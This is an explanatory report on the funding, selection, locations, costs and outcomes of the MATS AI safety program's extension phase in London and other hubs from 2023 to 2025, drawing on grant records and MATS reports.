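# Funding for the MATS extension phase in London and other hubs, 2023–2025

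## What was the MATS extension phase, and who took part?

MATS is a research training program for people entering AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It pairs newcomers with established researchers who mentor them. MATS called the newcomers scholars for most of this period and now calls them fellows. The program began in late 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which gave it its early name, SERI MATS. The letters MATS later stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, and according to MATS's current *Frequently asked questions* they now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. By the time of *Apply for MATS Winter 2023*, a call for applicants, the program had supported 155 scholars.

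From 2023 to 2025, MATS ran its main program twice a year, mostly in Berkeley, California. The program usually lasted ten weeks. Each scholar worked full time on one research project and met a mentor for at least an hour a week. MATS provided housing, an office and weekday meals. Scholars submitted a written research plan halfway through the program and presented their results at a symposium at the end. They could then apply to continue in the extension phase. MATS numbers its cohorts so that 5.0 is the fifth main program and 5.1 is its extension.

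The argument for an extension is that the ten-week main program is nearly over by the time a newcomer has learned the field, settled on a question and got some first experiments working. Scholars in 5.1 told MATS that they had only just built up momentum when the main program ended, and were far from publishable results. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, surveyed 5.0 scholars at the end of the main program and found that over 60% of respondents saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. Most scholars expected to write their first paper during the extension.

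MATS gave a second reason on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations. It said two months is sometimes too short to tell which researchers are promising. On this view the extension was also a longer trial, useful to future employers and funders as well as to the scholar.

The extension had much less day-to-day structure than the main program. Mentors stayed involved but met scholars less often, and research managers, MATS employees who help scholars plan and get unstuck, partly made up for this. MATS developed the role during 4.1, in autumn 2023. According to Rocket and colleagues, a staff member in London held a compulsory weekly check-in with each scholar of one mentor, Ethan Perez, to ask about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for Perez, who then received a weekly report. Perez said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.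 By 5.1, MATS had two full-time research managers in London and offered the service to every extension scholar. Many scholars also planned their work around the deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which fell about seven weeks into 5.1.

### How scholars got in

In 2023 and 2024, MATS chose extension scholars based on their mentor's endorsement, the grade on their research plan, and whether they had already won outside funding.

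An older edition of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* told applicants that the executive team usually deferred to the mentor's opinion. Mentors probably didn't rule out many scholars, though. When MATS asked the mentors of the summer 2023 cohort how strongly they supported each scholar's research continuing, they gave 94% of scholars at least a 7 out of 10, and 46% a 9 or a 10. One mentor later said he had given 7s and 8s to people he was excited about.

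The research plan had to describe how AI could cause harm, explain how the proposed work would reduce that danger, and set out a project with concrete goals. Former scholars did most of the grading, using a fixed scheme. The average grade was 74 out of 100 in summer 2023, and the median was 76 the following winter. The grades were noisy evidence of ability, since some scholars neglected the plan because they did not mean to apply or already had funding, and some mentors told their scholars to focus on research instead. Rocket and colleagues say that the grades informed extension decisions only occasionally, although they also list them among the three criteria.

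The remaining option was outside funding, typically a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes many small grants to individuals, or from Open Philanthropy, the largest known funder of MATS. MATS treated such a grant as both funding for the research and an independent judgement of it.

MATS accepted 25 of 33 applicants for 4.1 (76%) and 36 of 50 for 5.1 (72%). These rates overstate how easy it was for the cohort as a whole to get in, because scholars with no prospect of a grant had little reason to apply. Only 33 of the 60 scholars in the summer 2023 program applied.

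MATS later dropped the requirement that scholars secure their own funding, though it is hard to say exactly when. *Apply to MATS 8.0*, the March 2025 call for that year's summer program, listed only mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan as conditions for the extension. Yet the older questions-and-answers page still included the funding requirement after MATS had added winter 2026 dates to it. Because that page mixes old and new material, including summer 2025 dates, the call is the better guide to what the summer 2025 cohort faced. MATS now arranges the funding itself and says it has recently accepted about 80% of those who apply.

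### Why London

In October 2022, Open Philanthropy funded a London extension for a cohort that had started in Berkeley. Conjecture, an AI safety company, provided the office space and operations support. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records another grant in April 2023, for a London extension of the third cohort. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), the shared research office that came to house the extension, opened in September 2023, the month MATS 4.1 began.

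MATS has given several reasons for making London the default. The city has the largest concentration of AI safety researchers outside the San Francisco Bay Area, scholars could stay with others from their cohort, and some mentors lived in or near British time zones. The most concrete reason is immigration law. MATS says that foreign scholars can get permission to do independent research in London for up to six months, while visitors to the United States can stay for up to 90 days under the Visa Waiver Program or up to 180 days on a B-1 business visa.

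Those limits were tight for the 5.0 cohort, whose main program began on 8 January 2024 and whose extension ran from 1 April to late July. A scholar who entered on the waiver on the first day and stayed in the country would have had to leave in the first week of April, just as the extension was starting. A B-1 visa would have lasted until early July, about three weeks before the extension ended. Scholars could leave and apply to enter again, but that is an unreliable way to plan a research project. The limits didn't affect US citizens, and they matter less to others now that MATS supports J-1 exchange visas for its US programs. The visa argument also applies much better to a four-month extension than to a twelve-month one, which would exceed the six-month limit in London too.

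Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who co-founded and lead MATS, also co-founded LISA, according to their MATS staff biographies. Scholars were going to London before LISA existed, so this tie cannot explain why they first went there, but it does mean that MATS was not a disinterested judge of where its scholars should be based.

### How many took part, and where they worked

| Extension | Scholars in the main program | Applied | Continued | Where they worked | Announced length |
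|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2023) | No count found | No count found | No count found | London | No length found |
| 4.1 (autumn 2023) | 60 | 33 | 25 (or 26) | 16 at LISA, 2 at FAR Labs, 7 remote | 4 months |
| 5.1 (April–July 2024) | 63 | 50 | 36 | 16–20 at LISA, 4 at FAR Labs, 12–16 remote | 4 months |
| 6.1 (autumn 2024) | About 80–90 | No count found | No count found | No count found | 4 months |
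| 7.1 (spring–summer 2025) | About 80–90 | No count found | No count found | No count found | 4 months |
| 8.1 (from autumn 2025) | 98 | No count found | 75 | No count found | 6 months |

FAR Labs is a shared AI safety office in Berkeley. The ranges for 5.1 are head counts worked out from MATS's percentages.

MATS's report on the summer 2023 program lists 25 scholars for 4.1, which matches the sum of its counts by location, but its later report on 5.1 lists 26 for 4.1. One late admission would explain the difference.

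The sources disagree more about 5.1. In spring 2024, with the extension under way, Rocket and colleagues put 56% of the 36 scholars at LISA, 11% at FAR Labs and the rest remote. MATS's review after the extension puts 45% at LISA, 11% at FAR Labs and 45% remote. That is about 20 scholars at LISA in the first count and 16 in the second. The most likely explanation is that the first count recorded where scholars planned to work and the second recorded where they ended up working. Attendance figures support this. Of the London scholars, 58% used LISA regularly, 25% less often, and 17% rarely or never despite having signed up.

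If the later count is right, LISA hosted the same number of MATS scholars in 5.1 as in 4.1. The extension grew by eleven people, nine of them remote. Remote scholars mostly cited visas and personal reasons, and those already in the United States tended to prefer working from home to the Berkeley office. London was the default and the largest single site, but the typical 5.1 extension scholar did not work there.

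The older questions-and-answers page named London, Berkeley, Boston and Washington DC as hubs for the extension. MATS has since dropped Boston from the list. The published counts include no scholars in Boston or Washington, though some of the remote workers could have been there. MATS also offered 4.1 scholars space at Fixed Point, an office in Prague, but the counts include nobody there either.

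MATS does not appear to have published extension figures for 6.1 and 7.1. Ha (2025), in *MATS Summer 2025 Applications Closing Soon!*, wrote that the last two programs had supported about 80 to 90 scholars, apparently in each. If between 57% and 77% continued, as in the cohorts before and after, each extension had about 45 to 70 people. This rough estimate suggests that both extensions were larger than the two with detailed published counts.

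About 42% of the summer 2023 cohort continued into the extension, followed by 57% of the next cohort and 77% of the summer 2025 cohort. MATS accepted roughly three-quarters of applicants throughout, so the increase came mainly from more scholars applying. At an acceptance rate of 80%, the 75 scholars who continued from the summer 2025 cohort of 98 would imply about 94 applicants. By then, the extension had become the normal second part of MATS.

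MATS has published more about the scholars in its main program than about those in the extension. Almost half of the 5.0 cohort were still students. About 28% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college. Just over half of the symposium presentations dealt with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI models. The 36 scholars who continued into the extension may have differed from the rest, since they had a mentor's backing and, in most cases, a grant.

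### How long it lasted

The extension officially lasted four months in 2023 and 2024. The 4.1 extension ran for fifteen weeks, from 18 September 2023 to 1 January 2024, and 5.1 ran for about sixteen, from 1 April to 25 July 2024 (earlier announcements gave 19 or 26 July as the last day). Start dates were flexible. Individual grants did not always match the official calendar. Longterm Wiki's *6 months of funding for MATS 5.0 extension*, a copy of an LTFF record from January 2024, lists six months of support for one scholar, Aengus Lynch. MATS planned four months for 7.1, from 14 April to 2 August 2025.

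The longer extension first appears in the March 2025 call, *Apply to MATS 8.0*, which offered 6 to 12 months, still in London by default. When that cohort finished its main program, MATS said 75 of its members were entering a six-month extension. The older questions-and-answers page listed four to six months for the winter 2026 cohort. The change therefore reached scholars in the second half of 2025 at the earliest. It affects cost comparisons across the period, because each scholar's extension lasted about 50% longer in 8.1 than in 4.1 or 5.1.

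MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 scholars and 100 mentors, the largest program so far. In autumn 2026, MATS moved to three programs a year. Extensions now last 6 or 12 months, and more than 80% of scholars receive one, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

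## Who paid for the scholars' living costs and research?

During the main program, MATS covered scholars' housing, office, travel and computing costs, and a separate charity called AI Safety Support paid them a stipend. Rocket and colleagues report that the stipend was $40 an hour in summer 2023 and $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, the following winter. Scholars who went on to the extension in 2023 or 2024 usually had to replace most of that support with a grant they won themselves.

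On its older FAQ page, MATS told scholars to raise money midway through the main program for housing, daily expenses and office space. Those who wanted to work outside the four hubs also had to raise money for wages and computing, unless MATS's executive team decided otherwise. MATS would still arrange the office and supply support staff, but scholars would answer to their funders for their research progress.

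MATS's budget limited how many scholars it could admit in both summer 2023 and winter 2023–24. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS preferred to spend money on an extra scholar in the next program rather than save it for later ones, and that cutting the stipend made room for about 18 more people that winter. Spending this way leaves little money once each cohort finishes, which is probably why the extension depended on outside funding.

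### From research plan to grant application

Scholars based their grant applications on their research plans. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) describes the task for the summer 2024 cohort, a plan of two to five pages that MATS expected to take five to eight hours. MATS modelled the plan on its idea of a perfect application to LTFF. Of the 100 points, 20 were for describing the danger the project addressed, 40 for the argument that the project would reduce it, and 40 for the planned work and its outputs. Graders also checked whether the scholar had enough mentorship and money for computing to finish the project.

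The scholar then turned the plan into a grant proposal to LTFF, which shared most of the plan's reasoning but concentrated on work after the main program rather than during it. Thomas Larsen, an LTFF grantmaker, held a workshop for the winter 2023–24 cohort on how the fund made decisions and how much money it had, and MATS reports that he had done the same for the summer 2023 cohort. MATS research managers gave feedback on drafts. Scholars who substantially changed their project after winning a grant might have to ask LTFF for advice.

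Besides LTFF, the 2024 instructions pointed scholars to Open Philanthropy's early-career funding, Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation and several other funders. Some of these were a poor fit for someone who needed four months' rent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, required a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that receives the money on the applicant's behalf.

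Scholars had little time to secure funding before the extension began. The summer 2023 cohort reached its halfway point in early August, about six weeks before 4.1 began, and the winter cohort had about seven weeks. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave LTFF's median response time over the preceding 16 months as 29 days, so half of applicants waited longer than that. At the median speed, a scholar who applied on the day the plan was due would have had two or three weeks to arrange a move to London.

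Some scholars probably started the extension before their funding was confirmed. LTFF dates two grants for the 4.1 extension to October 2023, after it began on 18 September, and three grants for the 5.1 extension to April 2024, the month it began. LTFF may have made these decisions before the listed dates, but Rocket and colleagues, writing after 5.1 had begun, still counted two of the 50 extension applications as pending.

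### How good a test was an outside grant?

Because mentors were enthusiastic about nearly everyone, MATS had good reason to want an outside check as well. LTFF's grantmakers could compare MATS scholars with people outside the program, which MATS could not easily have done itself. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes the fund's $40,680 grant to Gabriel Mukobi, a master's student at Stanford. The fund's managers compared Mukobi with MATS graduates who were on the borderline for funding. They judged him better than the median MATS graduate at setting his own research direction, but noted that he might get less relevant mentorship than scholars on a MATS extension.

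Still, this check was not fully independent. MATS expected funders to ask for the same mentor endorsement it relied on, and usually to defer to that endorsement. It had also designed the research plan to suit LTFF, and an LTFF grantmaker had explained to scholars how the fund made its decisions. None of this is improper, and the advice may have prevented some bad applications. But a grant often reflected the scholar's skill at writing proposals and the same mentor's opinion that MATS had already relied on.

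A rejection was even harder to interpret, because it depended on how much money LTFF had, so the same proposal could have succeeded in one cohort and failed in the next. From May 2023 to March 2024, the fund approved 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%. Excluding applications rejected without a full review, the rate was 23.7%. Over the previous 16 months, these rates were 37.4% and 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues say LTFF raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available for the whole field, then several more times because the fund itself was short of cash. The standard peaked around September 2023, just as 4.1 was starting, and had returned to roughly its early-2023 level by the following spring.

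These rates cover all LTFF applicants, many of whom had no mentor and no finished pilot work, so MATS scholars probably did better. But they were at a particular disadvantage in early 2024, because the 5.0 cohort focused heavily on interpretability and LTFF had decided to be somewhat stricter about mechanistic interpretability, a branch of that field. The fund thought the area now had enough money and jobs elsewhere.

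The requirement also had drawbacks for scholars. Rocket and colleagues found that writing grant proposals was one of the career obstacles that shrank most during the winter program, while funding became a larger obstacle. The summer 2023 report describes another problem. Mentors evaluated scholars for the extension and possibly for outside funders, which gave scholars a reason to hide difficulties from the person best placed to help. MATS responded by keeping its coaching staff separate from anyone who evaluated scholars.

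Relying on so few funders added to the risk. If LTFF had funded all 36 scholars in 5.1 at $7,000 a month for four months, a typical rate among the grants below, it would have spent about $1 million. That is nearly a fifth of the $5.36 million the fund paid out in total over those 11 months. Open Philanthropy was not a fully separate source either, since it had matched donations to LTFF two to one.

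### What LTFF paid individual scholars

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list most of LTFF's grants from this period by name and briefly describe each. The table combines the extension grants to named scholars in that list with three others from LTFF's records, to Felix Hofstätter, Aengus Lynch and Iván Arcuschin.

| Scholar | Grant | Months | Per month | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abhay Sheshadri | $15,075 | 4 | $3,800 | Misuse of language models; removing knowledge from them |
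| Shashwat Goel | $12,000 | 3 | $4,000 | Removing knowledge from models |
| Aidan Ewart | $23,159 | 4 | $5,800 | Latent adversarial training |
| Garrett Baker | $17,500 | 3 | $5,800 | How values develop in AI systems |
| Hoagy Cunningham | $35,923 | 6 | $6,000 | A paper on sparse coding, and later research |
| Felix Hofstätter | $38,688 | 6 | $6,400 | Extension research |
| Teunis van der Weij | $30,458 | 4 | $7,600 | Personas, and models that underperform on purpose |
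| Arjun Panickssery | $34,100 | 4 | $8,500 | Whether models recognise their own writing |
| Aengus Lynch | $52,118.50 | 6 | $8,700 | Latent adversarial training; explaining personas |
| Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski | $27,892 | 3 | $9,300 | Extracting concepts from inside models |
| Danielle Ensign | $60,000 | 6 | $10,000 | Interpretability of Mamba, a type of language model |
| Iván Arcuschin | About $67,000 | 6 | About $11,200 | Four months of extension, two for a career switch |

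The median grant was about $7,000 a month, and the highest monthly rate was three times the lowest. Ten of the 12 scholars received more than the $4,800 a month that AI Safety Support had paid in the winter program. The grants now had to cover rent and possibly computing as well, so those ten scholars were not necessarily better off.

Most grant descriptions mention only a stipend, or "expenses" in van der Weij's case, and don't divide the money between living costs, computing and an office, so the monthly rates are hard to compare. LTFF did give a breakdown for Yuxiao Li, an independent interpretability researcher, who received $35,000 as a stipend and $10,000 for computing. If some of the larger extension grants included a similar share for computing, that would explain part of the gap between scholars. The research topic explains less of it, since Ewart and Lynch both worked on latent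 adversarial training, a way of making models safer by disturbing their internal workings during training, but Lynch's grant was worth 50% more per month.

Applicants' own requests may account for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues note that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked for a $71,000 stipend, well below what he could have earned elsewhere, and the fund gave him that amount. When MATS asked its alumni about the main program, 35% said they would have done it for nothing, and the rest named minimums averaging about $3,500 a month. Those answers assumed free housing and came from people who already knew the program had been worth their time, so they are weak evidence of how much a scholar would need for a summer in London.

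LTFF made other grants that belong in or near this group:

- Two anonymous researchers shared $53,400 for a six-month extension, about $4,450 each per month. They were writing a paper on whether AI systems could be trained not to reduce human agency.
- Another anonymous scholar received $7,400 for four months of part-time remote work under Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who specialises in interpretability.
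- Yoav Tzfati received $62,150 for four months to continue a MATS project on using debate to supervise AI systems. The length and the March 2024 date both fit 5.1. If this was an extension grant, its $15,500 a month was well above anything in the table.
- Chris Mathwin received $28,325 for six months of independent work after 4.1. That money paid for what came after the extension, so it does not count towards the extension's cost.

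The payout report omits grants to thirteen grantees, who received $529,819 in total and asked LTFF not to report on their grants publicly. It also omits Lynch's award, although Longterm Wiki dates it to January 2024, well within the period. Other entries may be extension grants that are not described as such. For example, Oscar Balcells received $40,356 in April 2024 for four months' research on how chatbots refuse requests, and the entry does not mention MATS.

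Six of the grants in the table date from March or April 2024 and add up to $180,292. Lynch's grant brings the total to about $232,000 for seven of the 36 scholars in 5.1. The other 29 could have had a less clearly labelled LTFF grant, money from Open Philanthropy or another funder, or some other income. The LTFF grants give a fair idea of what an individual award looked like, but their total is a minimum for what funders spent on the cohort.

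### What Open Philanthropy paid through organisations

Open Philanthropy also supported scholars indirectly by funding organisations that paid people or covered bills. Apart from the grants that paid for early London extensions through Conjecture, only one of the grants below was explicitly for the extension.

Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) records that grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended in October 2024. (Good Ventures is the foundation that supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money.) AI Safety Support received $709,567 so that up to 10 mentors and scholars could continue their research. Split equally among 10 people, that would be about $71,000 each, at least twice as much as any of the four-month LTFF grants in the table. The grant may have covered a longer period, mentors' pay or heavy computing costs, but the announcement gives no breakdown.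 Most of the cohort had to find money elsewhere, since 6.1 probably had at least 45 scholars.

In an earlier grant to the same charity, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $732,631 for the winter 2023–24 MATS program. That is about $11,600 for each of the 63 scholars, close to the $12,000 a scholar would earn in ten full-time weeks at $30 an hour. The grant therefore appears to have covered stipends for the main program, with little or nothing left for the 5.1 extension, so money for MATS shouldn't automatically count as money for the extension.

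MATS received two further grants totaling $3,382,029 in June 2024 for its next two programs, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). The grant description mentions mentorship, talks and workshops, but not an extension.

The total granted for research expenses is uncertain. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024) lists $660,000, awarded in December 2024, for projects by the winter 2024–25 cohort. Open Philanthropy lists two grants under the same title, with "(2025)" added, totaling $2,321,550 for the same cohort's research. The descriptions do not make clear whether those two grants include the $660,000. They seem more likely to be separate from it, because the titles have different years, and the total would then be $2,981,550. A cautious estimate should still use the range from $2.3 million to $3.0 million.

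That is $26,000 to $37,000 for each of the 80 to 90 scholars. This is a lot for research costs in a main program of about ten weeks, so some of it may well have paid for work in 7.1, when many of the same people were continuing the same projects. But Open Philanthropy gave the money for the cohort's research without specifying a phase, so none of it can safely be counted toward the cost of the extension.

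In May 2025, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $23,648,000 in general support for MATS over two years, or about $11.8 million a year. MATS could spend this on stipends, housing, computing, staff or any of its other work, including the extension, so the size of the grant doesn't show how much went to extension scholars.

### When MATS took over the bill

In July 2024, MATS still expected scholars to fund the extension through individual grants, and told the summer cohort that their research plans would be the basis for a grant proposal if they applied. MATS had dropped that condition by its March 2025 call, and its more recent announcements describe the extension as fully funded.

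The change probably happened in stages. The October 2024 grant to AI Safety Support collectively funded some people's extension work during 6.1, and the research money for the winter cohort may have reduced what scholars in 7.1 had to raise for computing. The $23.6 million then gave MATS enough to support a whole cohort without waiting for dozens of separate LTFF decisions. The summer 2025 cohort, whose extension began that autumn, is the first for which central funding looks clear. It is unclear who paid the living costs of scholars in 7.1.

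The new arrangement ended the uncertainty over funding, and scholars no longer had to persuade a second organisation that their project deserved money. Without that outside check, MATS relied more on its own review of research plans, now double-blind, to choose between scholars. Scholars were less exposed to a small funder's finances, but MATS itself became more dependent on one large funder.

EA Funds, which ran LTFF, has since closed it and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which Giving What We Can says launched in August 2026. LTFF's managers write in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they had better uses for their time and that unusual grants, including grants to individuals, are legally complex. The new fund will still make small grants.

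## What did the offices cost, and what did each scholar cost in total?

London office space had its own funders, separate from the grants that covered scholars' rent and food. The money first went to Conjecture, the company that hosted the early extensions. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) records a grant of $457,380 in October 2022 for office space and operations support. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture another $245,000 for the third cohort's extension. These two grants, $702,380 in total, are the clearest case of office funding given specifically for the extension. MATS does not appear to have published how many scholars Conjecture hosted, so the cost per desk is unknown.

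### From Conjecture to LISA

The next grant, of $282,300, went to a company called MATS London Ltd. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed it among its grants for the second half of 2023, but the fund's own process recommended nothing. All the money came from the investor Jaan Tallinn through Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that ran at the same time. Lightspeed split the grant into $185,300 and a later $97,000. The fund's advisers set their amounts after seeing Lightspeed's, to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both, so their recommendation of zero doesn't mean they disliked the project.

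The same announcement lists $885,000 in general support for MATS itself. Some of that money may have gone to London, but no evidence links it to the extension.

In a funding proposal on Manifund, LISA wrote that Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants had paid for its first six months. No Lightspeed grant is listed under LISA's name, so LISA probably meant the grant to MATS London Ltd. LISA's legal entity, Safe AI London Ltd, dates from June 2023, according to its Endole company profile. It is unclear whether MATS London Ltd and Safe AI London Ltd were the same company.

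Open Philanthropy also gave LISA $237,000 in general support, which Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) — General Support* dates to November 2023. If that was Open Philanthropy's share of the funding for the first six months, the two funders together provided about $519,000, a rate of roughly $1 million a year.

The later grants were larger. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support* (2024) records a grant of £563,600 in July 2024, and Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) records one of £1,268,000 in March 2025. Open Philanthropy gave another £640,000 specifically for LISA's coworking space.

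| When | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension: office and operations |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension of the third cohort |
| Second half of 2023 | MATS London Ltd | $282,300 | General support |
| November 2023 | LISA | $237,000 | General support |
| July 2024 | LISA | £563,600 (about $739,000) | General support |
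| March 2025 | LISA | £1,268,000 (about $1,647,000) | General support |
| Over two years | LISA | £640,000 (about $821,000) | Coworking space |

The four LISA grants total about $3.4 million, nearly five times what Conjecture received, but most of that money supported people outside the MATS extension. LISA also housed Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. A later LISA job advertisement lists five other programs that used the office, along with individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities.

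The extension would have used roughly 9% of LISA's desk space over a year. LISA budgeted for an office with room for 120 researchers, and sixteen MATS scholars, the number there in 4.1 and probably in 5.1, would have filled 13% of it. The yearly figure is lower because it assumes two four-month extensions a year. The share may have been larger in 2025, when the extension had grown.

### What a desk cost

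LISA's proposal set out three possible budgets for the next 12 months:

- **$1.22 million** would pay LISA's staff and keep a minimal office running. LISA put this at about $10,000 per researcher.
- **$2.28 million** would also subsidise space for individual researchers and new organisations. That works out at $19,000 per place.
- **$3.74 million** would add ten research fellowships at about $100,000 each.

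The second budget is probably closer to the full cost of a desk, since the subsidy would replace fees that some residents would otherwise have paid. But dividing it by 120 spreads the subsidy over everyone, including established organisations that may not have received any, so a subsidised desk could have cost more than $19,000 a year. The third budget can't be used to estimate desk costs. It is $1.46 million larger than the second, and the fellowships account for only about $1 million of that difference.

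LISA seems to have operated with little spare cash. At the end of June 2024 it had five employees and net assets of about £303,000, but only £25,770 in the bank, according to Endole. That would have covered about ten days of even the smallest budget. Open Philanthropy's grant the next month equalled about 60% of that budget for a year, so LISA had to raise the rest from fees and other donors.

LISA charged residents £450 a month for a hot desk (any free desk in a shared area) and £648 for a dedicated space, according to an undated price list. Weekday lunch and dinner added £340 a month. All these prices included VAT, and LISA offered to consider lower rates for people who could not afford them. At the exchange rate in LISA's proposal, $1.27 to the pound, a dedicated space came to about $9,900 a year, close to the $10,000 per researcher in the smallest budget. A resident who paid full price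 for a dedicated space therefore probably covered the basic cost of their place.

Extension scholars may have paid less. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that LISA charged long-term residents different rates depending on their circumstances. They listed the amenities as meals, round-the-clock access, monitors, meeting rooms, and help with immigration and accommodation. The price list charged for meals separately, so either the terms changed or some residents had a package that included food.

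LISA billed each extension scholar individually, which MATS said created extra administrative work for everyone involved. This billing also makes total spending harder to calculate. A scholar could pay LISA for a desk with a grant from a funder such as LTFF while Open Philanthropy also supported LISA directly. Adding the scholar's whole grant to the whole cost of the desk would count the desk fee twice.

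### LISA's ties to MATS

MATS and LISA had overlapping leadership. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who ran MATS, were also unpaid non-executive directors of LISA. LISA's operations director, Mike Brozowski, had previously managed the business side of the MATS program in London, and its operations lead had worked there too. Smith left LISA's board in July 2024, according to Endole. Kidd stayed, and the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists him as a trustee of the charity that LISA has since become. Another trustee is Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, which runs FAR Labs.

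The overlap was also a financial conflict of interest, because LISA charged the scholars who came. The conflict was fairly mild because LISA was a non-profit with no shareholders, scholars could work elsewhere, and Kidd and Smith were not responsible for admitting new members to LISA. The arrangement also let MATS start using a specialist office without first persuading an unrelated landlord to open one. Still, nobody independent of both organisations appears to have compared LISA's prices with those of an ordinary London coworking space.

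### Desks outside London

Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — FAR Labs Office Space* lists a $280,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to FAR.AI for FAR Labs in Berkeley. The office served AI safety researchers in general, and only a handful of MATS scholars worked there, so the grant can't be used to calculate a cost per scholar. Boston and Washington matter less because neither hub had any recorded scholars in 4.1 or 5.1.

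MATS did not usually pay for remote scholars' offices, although some got access to FAR Labs or Constellation, both shared AI safety offices in Berkeley. Others worked from home or had to find the money for a desk themselves. Applying London desk costs to the whole cohort would therefore overstate what funders spent on offices.

### What a six-month place in London cost

The main expense was the scholar's grant. Six months at $7,000 a month, roughly the median among the LTFF extension grants, comes to $42,000. Six months at LISA adds $5,000 under LISA's smallest budget or $9,500 under the next smallest.

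The cost of research managers is harder to estimate. If each of the two in London during 5.1 cost $120,000 a year, including taxes and overheads (an assumption, not a figure from MATS), together they would have cost $120,000 over six months. That is about $3,300 per scholar if they served all 36 people in the extension, or $7,500 if they served only the 16 at LISA. The middle estimate below uses the midpoint.

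| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, at $7,000 a month | $42,000 | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Desk at LISA | Already in the grant | $5,000 | $9,500 |
| Research managers | $3,300 | $5,400 | $7,500 |
| **Total** | **About $45,000** | **About $52,000** | **$59,000** |

The low estimate covers the case where the grant already included the desk fee. Many grants probably did, because MATS told scholars to raise money for office space.

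The total cost per scholar depends much more on the size of the grant than on the cost of the desk. With the middle figures for the desk and managers, the total is about $33,000 at the lowest monthly rate in the earlier table of LTFF grants and about $78,000 at the highest. None of these totals includes mentors' time, other MATS staff, or computing that someone else paid for.

The four-month extension that was usual before 8.1 would have cost about $35,000 on the same mid-range assumptions. The $52,000 estimate applies 2024 prices to the longer 2025 schedule, so the real cost of 8.1 could have been quite different.

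Open Philanthropy's October 2024 grant for the extension looks expensive by comparison. Based on the Good Ventures record, it came to about $71,000 per person if mentors and scholars filled all ten places, over a third more than the middle estimate. At the same monthly cost, that would have paid for about eight months per person. If fewer than ten people took part and AI Safety Support spent the whole grant, the cost per person was higher.

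### What MATS's figure of $35,000 covers

On its Manifund page, MATS told donors that it cost about $35,000 to fund one scholar "through the entirety of the program", excluding staff time. This figure almost certainly covers only the main program, since scholars were still raising their own money for the extension. When Kidd later asked for donations for summer 2025, he gave the same figure for adding a scholar to that program and described the London extension as an optional phase afterwards. The estimate for a four-month extension matches this figure only by coincidence.

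An extra scholar sometimes cost much less than $35,000. In an update to the fundraiser, Kidd reported that donations had paid for another 8.5 scholars in winter 2023–24 at $22,400 each, about $190,000 in total. That winter's stipend cut would have saved about $4,000 per scholar over ten full-time weeks, roughly a third of the difference. The rest may come from costs that hardly rise when one more person joins, such as seminars and events. MATS expected each extra scholar in summer 2024 to cost $24,400, but returned to the $35,000 figure when raising money for summer 2025.

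A scholar who completed both phases cost roughly $70,000 in total with four months in London, or $87,000 with six. These totals combine $35,000 for the main program with the middle estimates for the extension.

Both totals leave out staff time during the main program. MATS had eight full-time staff when it launched the fundraiser and was taking about 120 scholars a year. If those staff also cost $120,000 each, they would add about $8,000 per scholar, bringing the totals to roughly $78,000 and $95,000. The true figures would be slightly lower, because some of that staff time went to the extension and the estimate already includes the extension's research managers.

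## What did the funded scholars produce?

The best evidence on results comes from the 5.1 extension, which 36 scholars took part in during spring and summer 2024. MATS studied this cohort itself and published its findings in February 2025. Sixteen scholars, most of them based at LISA, answered a survey near the end of the extension. About five months after it ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 scholars about their work since. MATS warned that the people who replied may not represent the rest.

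### How many published

About 75% of scholars published their research in some form, which could be a conference paper, preprint, blog post or codebase. MATS does not say whether the 75% refers to the 18 respondents or to all 36 scholars.

Peer-reviewed publication is a stricter measure, and MATS reports it inconsistently. In its summary, MATS says that 57% of the scholars who published had work accepted at a conference. That would be 43% of the cohort (57% of the 75% who published), or 15 to 16 of 36 scholars. In the main text, it says that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper, which would be 20 to 21 scholars.

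The first reading fits the survey numbers better. No whole number of people out of 16, 18 or 36 comes to 57%. But if 14 of the 18 later respondents (78%) had published something, and eight of those 14 had an accepted paper, then 57% would be the share among those who published. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, and a few skipped questions could make it wrong. Still, 43% is the safer figure to use.

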